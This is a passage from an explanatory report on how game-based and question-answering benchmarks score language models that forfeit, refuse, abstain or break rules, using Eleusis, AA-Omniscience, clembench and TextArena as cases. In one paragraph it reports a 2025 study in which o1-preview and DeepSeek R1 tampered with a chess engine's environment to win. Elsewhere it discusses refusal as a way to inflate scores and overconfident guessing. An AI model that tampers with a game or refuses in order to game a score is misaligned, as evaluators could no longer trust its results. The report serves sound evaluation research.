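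Software can also check the moves before they reach the board. People often write such programs by hand for a particular game, and Lou and colleagues propose generating them automatically. Checking moves this way helps someone who wants a working agent, but the score then measures the model and the program together.

The third option is to replace the failed move with a random legal one, so the opponent has to win through play rather than by forfeit. But the penalty then depends on the opponent's strength. Against a strong engine, a random move at a critical moment is nearly as bad as a forfeit. Against LLM Chess's random player, it does almost no harm, and a model that never produced a legal move would score about 50%.

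The replacement rule would hide a good deal if applied to LLM Chess. Ordinary models scored 13% on average, but they would have scored about 49%, roughly the same as a program with no skill, if their forfeited games had come out even. Random moves also make the results noisier, because a lucky replacement can rescue a player. In the Llama game, a random replacement would have been the pawn capture one time in five.

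Organisers who use retries or replacements can still record every failed attempt. In *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, Saplin does this on the public LLM Chess leaderboard, which lists mistakes per 1,000 moves alongside wins.

### When an illegal move wins

All these rules depend on a program checking every move. Without that check, a model can win by breaking the rules. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them, and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some tried to tamper with the game. OpenAI's o1-preview did so in more than a third of its games and DeepSeek R1 in about a tenth, without any hint from the researchers, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it only after a nudge. Most attempts failed, but an outcome metric would count a successful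 one as a win over Stockfish.

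## Putting a price on a withheld guess: the Eleusis benchmark

In GameArena's Taboo, a model loses nothing by holding back its guess. In the Eleusis benchmark, a model loses one point for each turn it waits and two for each wrong guess, so it must judge when it has enough evidence to answer. Louapre built the benchmark at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and describes it in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (2026).

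Robert Abbott designed the original card game in the 1950s as a simulation of scientific discovery. One player invents a secret rule about which cards are allowed, and the others work it out by playing cards and seeing which ones the inventor accepts. In Louapre's version, a program holds the rule and a single model tries to find it, with no rival players.

### What a guess costs

The model holds 12 cards and plays one per turn, for up to 30 turns. For example, if the secret rule is that colours must alternate and the last accepted card was the jack of spades, the program rejects the ten of clubs but accepts the ace of diamonds. On any turn, the model may also guess the rule in words. A second language model translates the guess into code, and the program compares it with the secret rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. The guess is right if the two rules agree on every card.

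The score for a round is

score = (31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses.

A right guess on turn 10 scores 21. The same guess on turn 13 scores 18, or 16 if the model has already guessed wrong once. The round ends early if the running score falls to zero.

A model that never guesses has one point left by turn 30. Louapre doesn't specify whether the model keeps that point, but it scores at most one point either way. For comparison, the models averaged 25 points when the rule was "only spades".

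### When a guess beats waiting

Suppose that on turn 10 a model is 60% sure colours must alternate, and one more card would show whether it is right. Guessing now gains it one point over guessing a turn later if it is right, and loses it two points if it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so it should wait. At 80% the expected gain is +0.4, so it should guess. The break-even confidence is two thirds, the threshold Louapre gives.

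One card often isn't enough, however. "Only aces" is a simple rule, but aces are rare, so the models needed more evidence to confirm it. If settling the matter would take k more turns, a right guess now saves k points, and the threshold falls to 2/(2+k). The table shows the expected gain from guessing now:

| Chance the guess is right | One more card would settle it | Three more cards would settle it |
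|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| 80% | +0.4 | +2.0 |

Except near the end of a round, a model has no good reason to wait once it is more than two thirds sure, and it should often guess before then.

### The best rule-finder came fifth

Louapre tested 12 models on 26 rules, with three deals of the cards for each. Hugging Face later added three more models to the article. These are the average scores per round:

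| Score | Models |
|---|---|
| 17.3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 17.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 16.2 | Kimi K2 |
| 15.6 | GLM 4.7 |
| about 15 | GPT 5.2 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT 5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 14.0 | Gemini 3 Flash (high effort) |
| about 13 | DeepSeek R1, GPT 5 Mini, GPT OSS 120B, Gemini 3 Flash (low effort) |
| 11 to 12 | GPT OSS 20B, Claude Haiku 4.5 |

GPT 5.2 Pro found the rule in 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but ranked fifth. It made just 0.13 wrong guesses per round but waited an average of 4.6 turns to guess after it had the right rule. The standard GPT 5.2 followed the same pattern. It succeeded 81% of the time on the most complex quarter of the rules, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 4.5, yet Opus finished almost two points ahead overall.

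Louapre can measure how long a model waits to guess because each model has to write its best current rule and its confidence from 0 to 10 on every turn, even if it doesn't guess. GameArena's researchers had to ask for such hypotheses after the game.

These records also allow a second score, which Louapre calls "no-stakes," that leaves out the model's decision to commit to a guess. It counts the first correct rule a model writes down as a winning guess and ignores all wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 17.0 to 20.5, and Kimi K2 gains less than 3 points. GPT 5.2 Pro gains more than 6, which puts it above 21 and ahead of Opus.

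Louapre concludes that caution or boldness determines success almost as much as the ability to find the rule. That is true of GPT 5.2 Pro, but the evidence for the other models is weaker. Most of them gained about three to five points from the rescoring, so their order changed little. The rescoring also relies on hindsight, so even a player with perfect judgement couldn't reach its no-stakes score. For example, a model that writes down the right rule on turn 4 with 30% confidence gets full credit, although guessing then might have been a bad bet.

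Louapre also combines the two kinds of loss in a "boldness index", which is the points lost to wrong guesses minus the points lost to waiting. Models near zero supposedly strike a good balance, but the subtraction can hide large losses:

| Model | Lost to wrong guesses | Lost to waiting | Boldness index | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.3 | 4.6 | −4.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 | −2.9 | 4.1 |
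| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 4.6 |

DeepSeek V3.2 looks almost perfectly balanced, but it loses more points per round than GPT 5.2. It guesses too early in some situations and too late in others.

### Eighty per cent sure and usually wrong

A model can time its guesses well only if its confidence matches its accuracy, and for most of the models it didn't. When they reported 80% confidence, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time. If one more card would show whether the rule is right, a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 1.4 points on average. The two GPT 5.2 models' confidence matched their accuracy most closely.

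The 20% figure may exaggerate the problem because Louapre counts turns rather than rules. A wrong rule that a model holds for ten turns counts as ten errors, whereas a right rule usually adds few turns to the count because the model guesses it and the round ends. But this can't account for all of the overconfidence, because a model whose confidence was accurate on every turn would still be measured as accurate.

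Most models partly made up for their overconfidence by waiting to guess until their confidence was above two thirds. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort guessed only a third of the time even at 90% confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 often guessed at 70% confidence, which would have been a good policy if its confidence had been accurate, but it finished near the bottom.

Louapre describes the models as having "scientist personalities", such as cautious or bold, which sounds more fixed than the evidence supports. Gemini 3 Flash was much bolder at high effort, guessing more than 60% of the time at 90% confidence. Louapre used only one prompt, so he didn't test whether different instructions would change the models' behaviour. He also had no human players for comparison.

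### The threshold for a single question

On an ordinary question-answering test, a model can't wait for more evidence. It either answers or admits that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − λ(1−p)

from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than λ/(1+λ). The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer costs 1 point, 75% if it costs 3 and 90% if it costs 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worthwhile.

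Adding λ to every score and dividing by 1+λ puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A right answer then scores 1, a wrong one 0, and no answer λ/(1+λ), which is also the confidence threshold for answering. A test that gives 0.75 for "I don't know" therefore encourages a model to answer only if it is at least 75% sure. In GameArena's Taboo, a refusal scores 1, so a model should answer only if it is certain.

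### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Most tests for language models have the opposite problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a reasonable answer that contains made-up facts. They argue that such scoring is one reason models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. Developers choose and train models to score well on these tests, so the models learn to guess, much as students do in exams that don't penalise mistakes.

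For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. On a test that counts only right answers, the guesser wins 64 to 60. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the guesser loses 60 to 28.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* article by the same researchers, develops the argument and gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

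### How widely models differ in guessing

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, penalises wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so λ is 1 and a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

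The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of answering partially or admitting that it doesn't know. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. This difference alone put GPT-5 about ten points behind on the main score.

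A null player that always says "I don't know" has a perfect hallucination rate of 0%. Its main score is 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. The null player would still score 0, but most models' scores would rise. GPT-5's, for example, would go from about −10 to about +14.

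The leading models now score well above zero, but they still differ widely in how often they guess. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), two of Google's Gemini 4 models share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't indicate wide knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest main score, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 57%.

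Models can also guess less often without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on the previous version of the test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no drop in accuracy.

Whether the bolder or the more careful model comes out ahead depends on the penalty. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that answers only 60% of the questions correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4%:

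| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Careful model | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 67 | 58 | 0 |
| 3 | 43 | 55 | 0 |
| 9 | −29 | 46 | 0 |

The careful model takes the lead once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 1.8 points. At a penalty of 9 points, Fable would score below the null player. These figures assume that both models give the same answers whatever the penalty, which is reasonable only if nobody tells them what it is.

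### Telling the player the price

The AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. Whether a model should answer depends on the size of that penalty. A model that is 40% sure should stay silent if a mistake loses a full point and answer if it loses half a point.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty and the matching threshold in the instructions. (Their 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but by its own formula the penalty should be 3.) They argue that a model told the threshold can adjust its caution to match. Without that information, no single model can be best at every threshold unless it is always right, because each threshold calls for a different amount of caution.

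They tested this for the *Nature* article by giving four models the SimpleQA questions with and without the scoring rule. With the rule, the prompt said that not answering would earn half the credit of a right answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1. In a further condition, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. The scores run from −1 to 1:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
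|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Every model scored higher when it knew the rule, and higher still with the consistency check. Under ordinary accuracy scoring with no stated rule, the same check lowered all four models' scores, including GPT-5's, which fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made the model more reliable.

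Stating the penalty wasn't enough to correct the models' overconfidence. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, worse than a null player would have.

There is also a case for leaving the penalty unstated. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test with a hidden penalty is closer to everyday use. It can show whether a model treats a mistake about a lift's weight limit as more serious than one about an acronym. But such a test measures judgement about consequences, and designers don't need to hide the payoffs in a game meant to measure reasoning.

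Stating the penalty for silence also doesn't help if the penalty is wrong. For example, if the instructions for GameArena's Taboo explained that silence always wins, a sensible model would never speak.

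## Scoring rule-following and skill separately: clembench and the TextArena model

Penalizing a model for not responding still produces a single score, which can be equally low whether the model plays badly or fails to follow the rules. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), a set of conversation games from the University of Potsdam, reports skill and rule-following separately. It started with five kinds of game, including Taboo, the letter-guessing game Wordle and a game in which one player tells the other what to draw. A program called the Game Master checks every move before passing it on to the other player. Usually the same model plays as both players.

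clembench's Taboo is cooperative. The describer must avoid the target word and three related words, and the guesser has three tries. Both players win if it succeeds, so neither gains anything by staying silent, unlike in GameArena's version. The quality score is 100/n for a correct guess on try n, which gives 100, 50 or 33, and 0 if all three tries fail.

### Lost games and aborted games

A game is lost if both players follow the rules and the guesser still doesn't find the word. If either player breaks a rule, the Game Master aborts the game, and it has no quality score at all. The describer must begin each message with the label "CLUE:" and the guesser with "GUESS:", so the format decides many cases:

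| Move | What happens |
|---|---|
| The describer replies that it can't take part | aborted, because the label is missing |
| The describer gives a good clue without the label | aborted |
| The describer uses a forbidden word | aborted |
| The describer gives a correctly labelled but useless clue | play continues, and the game is probably lost |
| The guesser asks for another clue instead of guessing | aborted, because the label is missing |
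| The guesser writes "GUESS: pass" | counts as a wrong guess |

A refusal therefore aborts the game only because it lacks the "CLUE:" label. If the describer put that label in front of its apology, the Game Master would pass the apology on to the guesser. A describer that withholds a clue in the right format loses the game instead of aborting it.

Oddly, under the describer's instructions, using a forbidden word loses the game, but the statistics count the game as aborted. A lost game adds a zero to the quality average, while an aborted game is left out. A describer that uses a forbidden word whenever it can't find a good clue will therefore have a higher quality score than one that keeps trying and fails.

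Chalamalasetti and colleagues admit that the format check rejects even slight variations. In one game they print, with the target word "Israel", the Game Master aborted play because the describer had left out the required label. The share of completed games therefore measures how well models follow both a particular format and the rules of Taboo.

### Two numbers and their product

For each game, clembench reports the share of attempts that the players completed and the average quality of those attempts. Multiplying the two gives a combined score. A model that completes 60% of its games at quality 80 scores 48, and so does one that completes 96% at quality 50. Only the separate scores show that the first model needs to follow instructions better and the second needs to play better.

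The product is the basic formula with a refusal value of 0, extended to every kind of aborted game. The win rate for SPAG, the training method based on Adversarial Taboo, also leaves out rule-breaking games, but the number excluded is not reported. clembench publishes the share of games it leaves out.

These are the Taboo results from 2023, with the product added:

| Model | Games completed | Quality | Product |
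|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.9% | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| Claude 1.3 | 76.9% | 68.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3 | 28.8% | 76.5 | 22.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 5.1% | 100 | 5.1 |

Vicuna, a small open model, completed only 3 of 59 games, but its quality score is perfect because the guesser got the word on the first try in all three. GPT-3 and GPT-4 have almost the same quality score, although GPT-4 won 48 games and GPT-3 won 13. Chalamalasetti and colleagues note that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 share much of their knowledge and are about equally good at Taboo when they complete a game, but GPT-3.5 had further training on human feedback and completed more than twice as many games.

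In other games, some models scored higher on rule-following than on skill. Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5 completed every game of standard Wordle with a quality score of 0, because they kept guessing five-letter words but never found the right one. In the drawing game, GPT-3.5 completed more games than GPT-4 (97.5% against 77.5%) but drew much less accurately (60 against 89). GPT-4 often broke the format by writing several turns' worth of instructions in a single message.

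All these models are now very old. The second version of the benchmark, which Schlangen and colleagues described in 2025, has 14 text games with 817 instances. They also report human results for the original games, except two variants of Wordle. People completed every game, with an average quality of 86.9. OpenAI's o3-mini, then the best model on the leaderboard, reached 82.2 on the same games, so the gap in quality was small.

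*Legal Is Not Good* (2026) shows that small models can follow the rules and still play badly. The researchers tested two models, with roughly 8 and 3 billion parameters, on a newer strategy game called hexfolk. When the models answered in free text, about 98% of their decisions were illegal or malformed. Restricting them to legal moves eliminated these errors, but they still lost most of their games to a program that chose legal moves at random. Replays showed that they did little with each turn. A benchmark that reported only rule-following would have recorded an improvement from about 2% to 100% and missed the weak play.

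### How a model can gain by failing

To rank models across all its games, clembench computes a single number called the clemscore:

clemscore = (average quality across games) × (average share completed across games).

The clembench website presents the clemscore as an indicator of how well a model follows detailed instructions and holds a goal-directed conversation. But the formula averages completion rate and quality across games before multiplying them, so a model can get credit for following the rules of one game and playing well at another. Suppose a model completes all of its Wordle games at quality 0 and 10% of its Taboo games at quality 100. Its clemscore is 55% of 50, or 27.5. Multiplying the two numbers for each game first and then averaging the results would give 5.

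The effect is large for weak models. Vicuna's clemscore in 2023 was 4.24, while the average of its products was 1.20. For GPT-4, the two figures were 59.5 and 58.5.

A game that a model never completes has no quality score to average. The clemscores published in 2023 match the formula only if the quality average leaves such games out. A model that never completes a game therefore loses credit for rule-following, but its quality average may rise.

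GPT-3 would have benefited from this. It completed only 8 of 50 attempts at a form-filling game called private/shared, with a quality of 14.1, well below its average. If it had refused those eight as well, its average quality would have risen from 35.5 to 39.0, its average share completed would have fallen from 44.5% to 42.2%, and its clemscore would have risen from 15.8 to 16.5. Giving a game with no completed attempts a quality of 0 would remove this reward for refusing.

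### Clues that break no rules and help nobody

A test that only counts forbidden words would give full marks to a Taboo describer that says nothing, so researchers also have to check whether the clues work. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Don't Say It!*.

Two open models described the target words on 194 cards copied from an Italian edition of Taboo, using at most 30 words per description. The models were Google's Gemma 3, in its 4-billion-parameter version, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model wrote one description per card and could not add a clue after a wrong guess.

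The researchers compared several ways of keeping the models away from forbidden words. The simplest was a prompt that listed the words and banned them, along with anything from the same root. Two others blocked the words mechanically. One ruled out matching word fragments before the model started writing, and the other checked each finished word and made the model go back if it was forbidden. The last method, tried only on Gemma, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into features associated with particular concepts. The researchers pushed Gemma's activity away from the features for the forbidden words, without telling it what those words were. As a baseline, the models also described the targets with no restrictions.

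A description counted as compliant if it contained no forbidden word, no word from the same root and not the target word itself. To test whether it was any use, the researchers gave it to a second copy of a model and checked whether the beginning of the target word was among the ten continuations that the model considered most likely. These are the results for Gemma as both describer and guesser:

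| Method | Compliant | Target in top ten | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| no restrictions | 34.0% | 24.7% | 8.4% |
| words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| words blocked in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% | 17.2% |
| words blocked during writing | 96.4% | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| internal steering | 55.7% | 21.1% | 11.8% |
| *silent describer (hypothetical)* | *100%* | *about 0%* | *about 0%* |

The silent describer comes first in the second column and last in the others. Prompting also looks much better than steering on compliance, but the prompted descriptions were harder for the guesser to work from. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes too cautious and writes vague clues, whereas a model that can't produce those words is pushed towards more precise alternatives.

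The product is only a rough estimate of how often a description was both legal and useful. It would be exact only if legal and illegal descriptions were equally easy to guess from. Illegal ones are probably easier, because they contain words closely tied to the target, so the products for steering and for no restrictions are probably too high. An exact figure would require counting the descriptions that passed both tests.

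Eight people also tried to guess the targets. They guessed correctly for 15 of 64 prompted descriptions (23%), 24 of 63 written with blocked words (38%) and 9 of 29 from the steered model (31%). The differences are uncertain because the samples are small. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 23% and 38% about 7% of the time.

Part of that gap may also come from descriptions that gave away the answer. The prompt didn't forbid the target word. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used it in 17.5% of its descriptions when other words were blocked, compared with 3.1% when it was only prompted. Candussio and colleagues don't mention removing these descriptions before people saw them.

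The comparison with human describers makes the strongest case for a second test. People who took time to write their descriptions complied with the rules 97.5% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b with reasoning complied 97.4% of the time when prompted. By violations alone they are equals. But other people guessed the target from 85% of the human descriptions, and from only 23% of the prompted ones by the two models. People who described the word aloud, with no preparation, complied just 82% of the time, worse than Gemma, and their listeners guessed 95% of the words. (The spoken version was easier for the guesser, because the speaker could adjust the description along the way.)

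Scores also depend on which model guesses. Given the written human descriptions, Gemma never ranked the target first and had it in its top ten only 25% of the time. gpt-oss-20b had it in its top ten 2.5% of the time. A benchmark that used either model as its only guesser would make people look bad at Taboo. clembench has a similar problem because it usually scores a pair of players together. Chalamalasetti and colleagues partly separated the roles by pairing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and quality was much higher when GPT-4 was the describer.

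### What TextArena does with an invalid move

clembench checks rules in a fixed set of games that its own team designed. TextArena is a larger, open collection to which anyone can add a game, so its treatment of rule violations varies. Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TEXTARENA*, launched it with more than 50 text games and a website where models play each other and people.

TextArena's ratings come from TrueSkill, which stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. These start at 25 and about 8.3. A surprising result changes the estimate more than an expected one. TrueSkill uses only the final result, so a win by forfeit counts as much as any other win. In a caption to their early rankings, Guertler and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on how well a model plays and on whether it understands the rules and format. Some reasoning models,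 for instance, revealed their own cards or secret roles.

Each game's programmer decides what an invalid move costs. TextArena's *Create a Game*, a guide for programmers, describes a standard function for reporting such moves, "with consequences ranging from warnings to game loss". *MINDGAMES* (2026) reveals how much this matters. It analyses a competition held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, in which 76 teams entered 944 programs in four TextArena games. In the final stage, the share of games with at least one error was:

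| Game | Games with an error | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, three players | 0% | the system substitutes a default move |
| Colonel Blotto, dividing troops between battlefields | 8.5% | ends the game |
| Codenames, giving one-word clues to a partner | 38.6% | ends the game |
| Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 50.3% | some are corrected, others count |

The Prisoner's Dilemma had zero errors partly because the system turns every unreadable decision into a legal one. A program that never followed the format would also have no errors. In Codenames, all 339 errors were clues that gave away a hidden word, much like saying a forbidden word in Taboo, and each decided a game.

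In Secret Mafia, a few programs made most of the errors, and a player could do well because someone else in its match failed. *MINDGAMES* calls this an error-survival confound, meaning that the ranking may reward outlasting other players' mistakes as much as strategy. Suppose that in a two-player game, a player forfeits 20% of its matches, its opponents forfeit 30%, and it wins 40% of the rest. If forfeits count as losses, its win rate is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50%. The player looks average but loses 60% of the matches that are played to the end, assuming no draws.

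Removing forfeits can change which model ranks higher. Lou and colleagues automatically generated checking programs that prevented every illegal move in 145 TextArena games. With these programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. That doesn't mean Flash is better at strategy, especially if Pro was still losing games through illegal moves.

### A statistical model with two parts

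*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, separates rule-following from skill in existing results, which avoids the expense of running every match again with a checking program. The paper fits its framework to about 38,000 TextArena matches, some with human players, covering 57 models and 30 two-player games.

The framework treats each match as two steps. In the first, the match either ends prematurely, through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, or reaches a proper finish. In the second, which applies only to matches that finish, one side wins or the two draw. If e is the chance of a premature ending, the probabilities are

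P(premature ending) = e

P(finished and won) = (1 − e) × P(win, given that the match finished),

and likewise for draws and losses. The researchers call the ability to avoid failures reliability and the ability to win valid games proficiency. Unlike TrueSkill, the framework can tell a model that plays well but often breaks down from one that always finishes and usually loses.

These chances are hard to estimate because many pairs of models never met in a given game. The 57 models form 1,596 pairs, which makes 47,880 combinations across 30 games, more than the number of matches. To handle this, the framework places models and games in a shared skill space with only a few dimensions, which both steps use. Each model has a short list of skill values, and its results in one game help to predict its results in others.

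A simplified example shows how such a space works. Suppose there are two skills, and each game has a weight for each of them. Model X has skill values of 1.5 and 0.5, and Model Y has 0.5 and 1.0. X's advantage in a game is

a₁(x₁ − y₁) + a₂(x₂ − y₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the game's weights, and x and y are the two models' skill values. A standard curve, the logistic function, turns the advantage into a chance of winning. In a word game with weights of 1.0 and 0.1, X's advantage is 0.95 and its chance of winning is 72%. In a board game with weights of 0.1 and 1.0, the advantage is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. Another set of weights could turn the same skill values into a chance of finishing the match. A computer fits the values and weights to the recorded results, as it does for Bradley-Terry ratings. The skills it finds don't come with names, so researchers have to interpret them by looking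 at which games depend on them.

According to the researchers, the resulting skill values can be used to rank models, find models with similar strengths, and predict performance on other tasks, such as mathematics problems. Success at prediction is encouraging, but almost any measure of general ability would predict mathematics scores to some extent. The predictions support the two-part design only if they are more accurate than those from a model that counts every forfeit as an ordinary loss.

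The framework also can't detect abstention that the rules allow. In TextArena's game Don't Say It, each player has a secret word and tries to get the other to say it. The code in the programmers' guide checks only whether a message contains the opponent's word. A program that sent blank messages could never lose, and because blank messages aren't invalid moves, they wouldn't end the match early. The framework would rate the program as perfectly reliable and, if its matches ended in draws at the turn limit, moderately proficient.

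### The games that nobody finished

Both clembench and the two-part framework measure skill only on completed games, so they overstate it if models tend not to finish the harder ones, just as dropping refused games can. The shared skill space only partly corrects this, because it can estimate a missing result from similar games but can't account for a model failing to finish a particular match because the position had become difficult.

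clembench has a case that looks suspicious. When GPT-4 described words to GPT-3.5, the quality score was 93.6, far above the 76.2 for two copies of GPT-4. The describer was the same model with the same settings, so the opening clues should have been practically identical. Yet the mixed pair completed only 39 of 59 games, compared with 56, and won 37, compared with 48. GPT-3.5 may have been the better guesser in this game. Or it may have broken the format when it was stuck, so that games it would have lost became aborted games and dropped out of the average.

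The mixed pair failed to complete 45% of the games with rare words and about 28% of the others, and rare words were also harder to guess. But giving the three word-frequency groups their proper weight lowers the quality score only to 92.6, so word frequency explains very little of the difference. It is a crude measure of difficulty, though, and the aborted games may have been harder in other ways.

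Since nobody can know how the missing games would have gone, the safest approach is to work out the extremes. Model A from the opening example won 30 of the 60 games it played and refused 40. If it would have lost all 40, its true win rate is 30%. If it would have won them all, the rate is 70%. In general, with conditional skill s and a share r of missing games, the true rate lies between

(1 − r)s and (1 − r)s + r.

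The range is always as wide as the share of missing games. It accounts only for those games, and in a sample of 100, chance adds about nine points of uncertainty at either end.

The lower limit is the same as clembench's product. Of the two models that scored 48, the one that completed 60% of its games at quality 80 could have averaged anywhere from 48 to 88 over all its games, while the one that completed 96% at quality 50 could have averaged only 48 to 52. In Taboo, the range is 62 to 96 for GPT-4 paired with GPT-3.5 and 72 to 77 for GPT-4 paired with itself, so the results don't settle which pair was better.

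When enough games are missing, the limits are almost uninformative. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests models on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In a version that restricts information about the game, Mistral Large 3 forfeited 310 of 357 attempts before making a single move, and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 313. The range between the limits is at least 87 percentage points wide for each model. These results are highly informative about the models' reliability, but the few dozen remaining games are not enough to rank how well they play xiangqi.

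Model B won 55 of 100 games, which falls inside Model A's range of 30% to 70%, so the range alone doesn't show which is better. A reasonable assumption can narrow it. If the games A refused were at least as hard for it as the ones it played, it would have won at most half of them, which puts its true rate between 30% and 50%, below B's. That assumption suits a chess player that fails in complicated positions, but not a model whose refusals depend on the wording of the task, because the games it refused might well have been the easy ones.

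## What the remedies fix and what they cost

The table shows the score a player would get under each game's rules by refusing every turn. Scores run from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Game | Score for always refusing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GameArena's Taboo | 1 | asking for the model's guesses afterwards |
| GameArena's Akinator and Bluffing | 0 | the same |
| Adversarial Taboo, original rules | about 0.5 in either role, or 0 if failing the relevance check loses | draws, a forced guess, a relevance check |
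| Adversarial Taboo, SPAG's rules | about 0.5 in either role, or void | draws, void games |
| ZeroSumEval's password game | sentinel 1, infiltrator 0 | none |
| Tensor Trust | defender barred from entering | a code the guard must accept |
| SaTML contest | defender barred from entering | an exam on ordinary questions |
| *Gandalf the Red* | defender 1 − λ | a deduction for blocking ordinary users |
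| MakeMeSay | manipulator 0 | testing a version without safety measures |
| Kaggle's chess and LLM Chess | 0 | retries |
| MathQuiz | teacher 0, student equal to the share of invalid questions | retries |
| PyJail | defender 0, attacker about 0.98 | none |
| Eleusis | at most 1 point (tested models averaged 11 to 17) | a price on waiting and on wrong guesses |
| clembench's Taboo | no quality score, combined score 0 | separate scores |
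| TextArena's Don't Say It | about 0.5 if unfinished games are draws | a two-part statistical model |

A model gains most from refusing in roles where it has to prevent something, such as a password leak. It usually gains nothing by refusing when it has to make something happen. MathQuiz and PyJail are exceptions because the opponent often defeats itself.

### Losses, draws and void games

Suppose three models would each win 50 of 100 games if they played them all. The first plays every game. The second refuses 40 at random. The third refuses 40 of the 50 games it would have lost, for instance by declining to move once its position is hopeless.

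| Player | Refusals count as losses | Refusals count as draws | Refused games are void |
|---|---|---|---|
| plays every game | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| refuses 40 games at random | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| refuses 40 games it would have lost | 50% | 70% | 83% |
| refuses every game | 0% | 50% | no score |

Counting refusals as losses is the only one of these rules under which no model can gain by refusing. It suits benchmarks of usefulness and any score that developers might train their models to raise. But as the second row shows, it also makes an unwilling model look weak, so it is a poor choice for tests of dangerous abilities, such as MakeMeSay.

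Draws look fair in the second row only because that model wins exactly half its games. They also give the quitter 20 extra points and give a program that does nothing the same score as an average player. A draw makes sense when both sides played and neither achieved its aim, as can happen in Adversarial Taboo. Even then, organisers should list draws in a separate column.

Voiding refused games measures the second model correctly and the third one worst of all. If a content filter blocks a game before the first move, the model can't be escaping a bad position, although the filter may still block some kinds of game more than others. A refusal on move 30 is more suspicious because the model could be losing by then. Organisers could therefore void the early refusals, count the later ones as losses and publish both numbers.

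### Forced guesses and relevance checks

Forcing a silent player to guess can show whether it is able to identify the answer, but the guess may also be right by luck. A blind guess is almost never right in Adversarial Taboo, which has hundreds of target words. In Bluffing it would be right half the time, so forcing a verdict would raise the null player's score from 0 to 0.5. The method works best when there are many possible answers and a program can recognise the right one. It also tests only what the player can identify at the end. To discourage stalling before then, a game needs a penalty for waiting, as in Eleusis.

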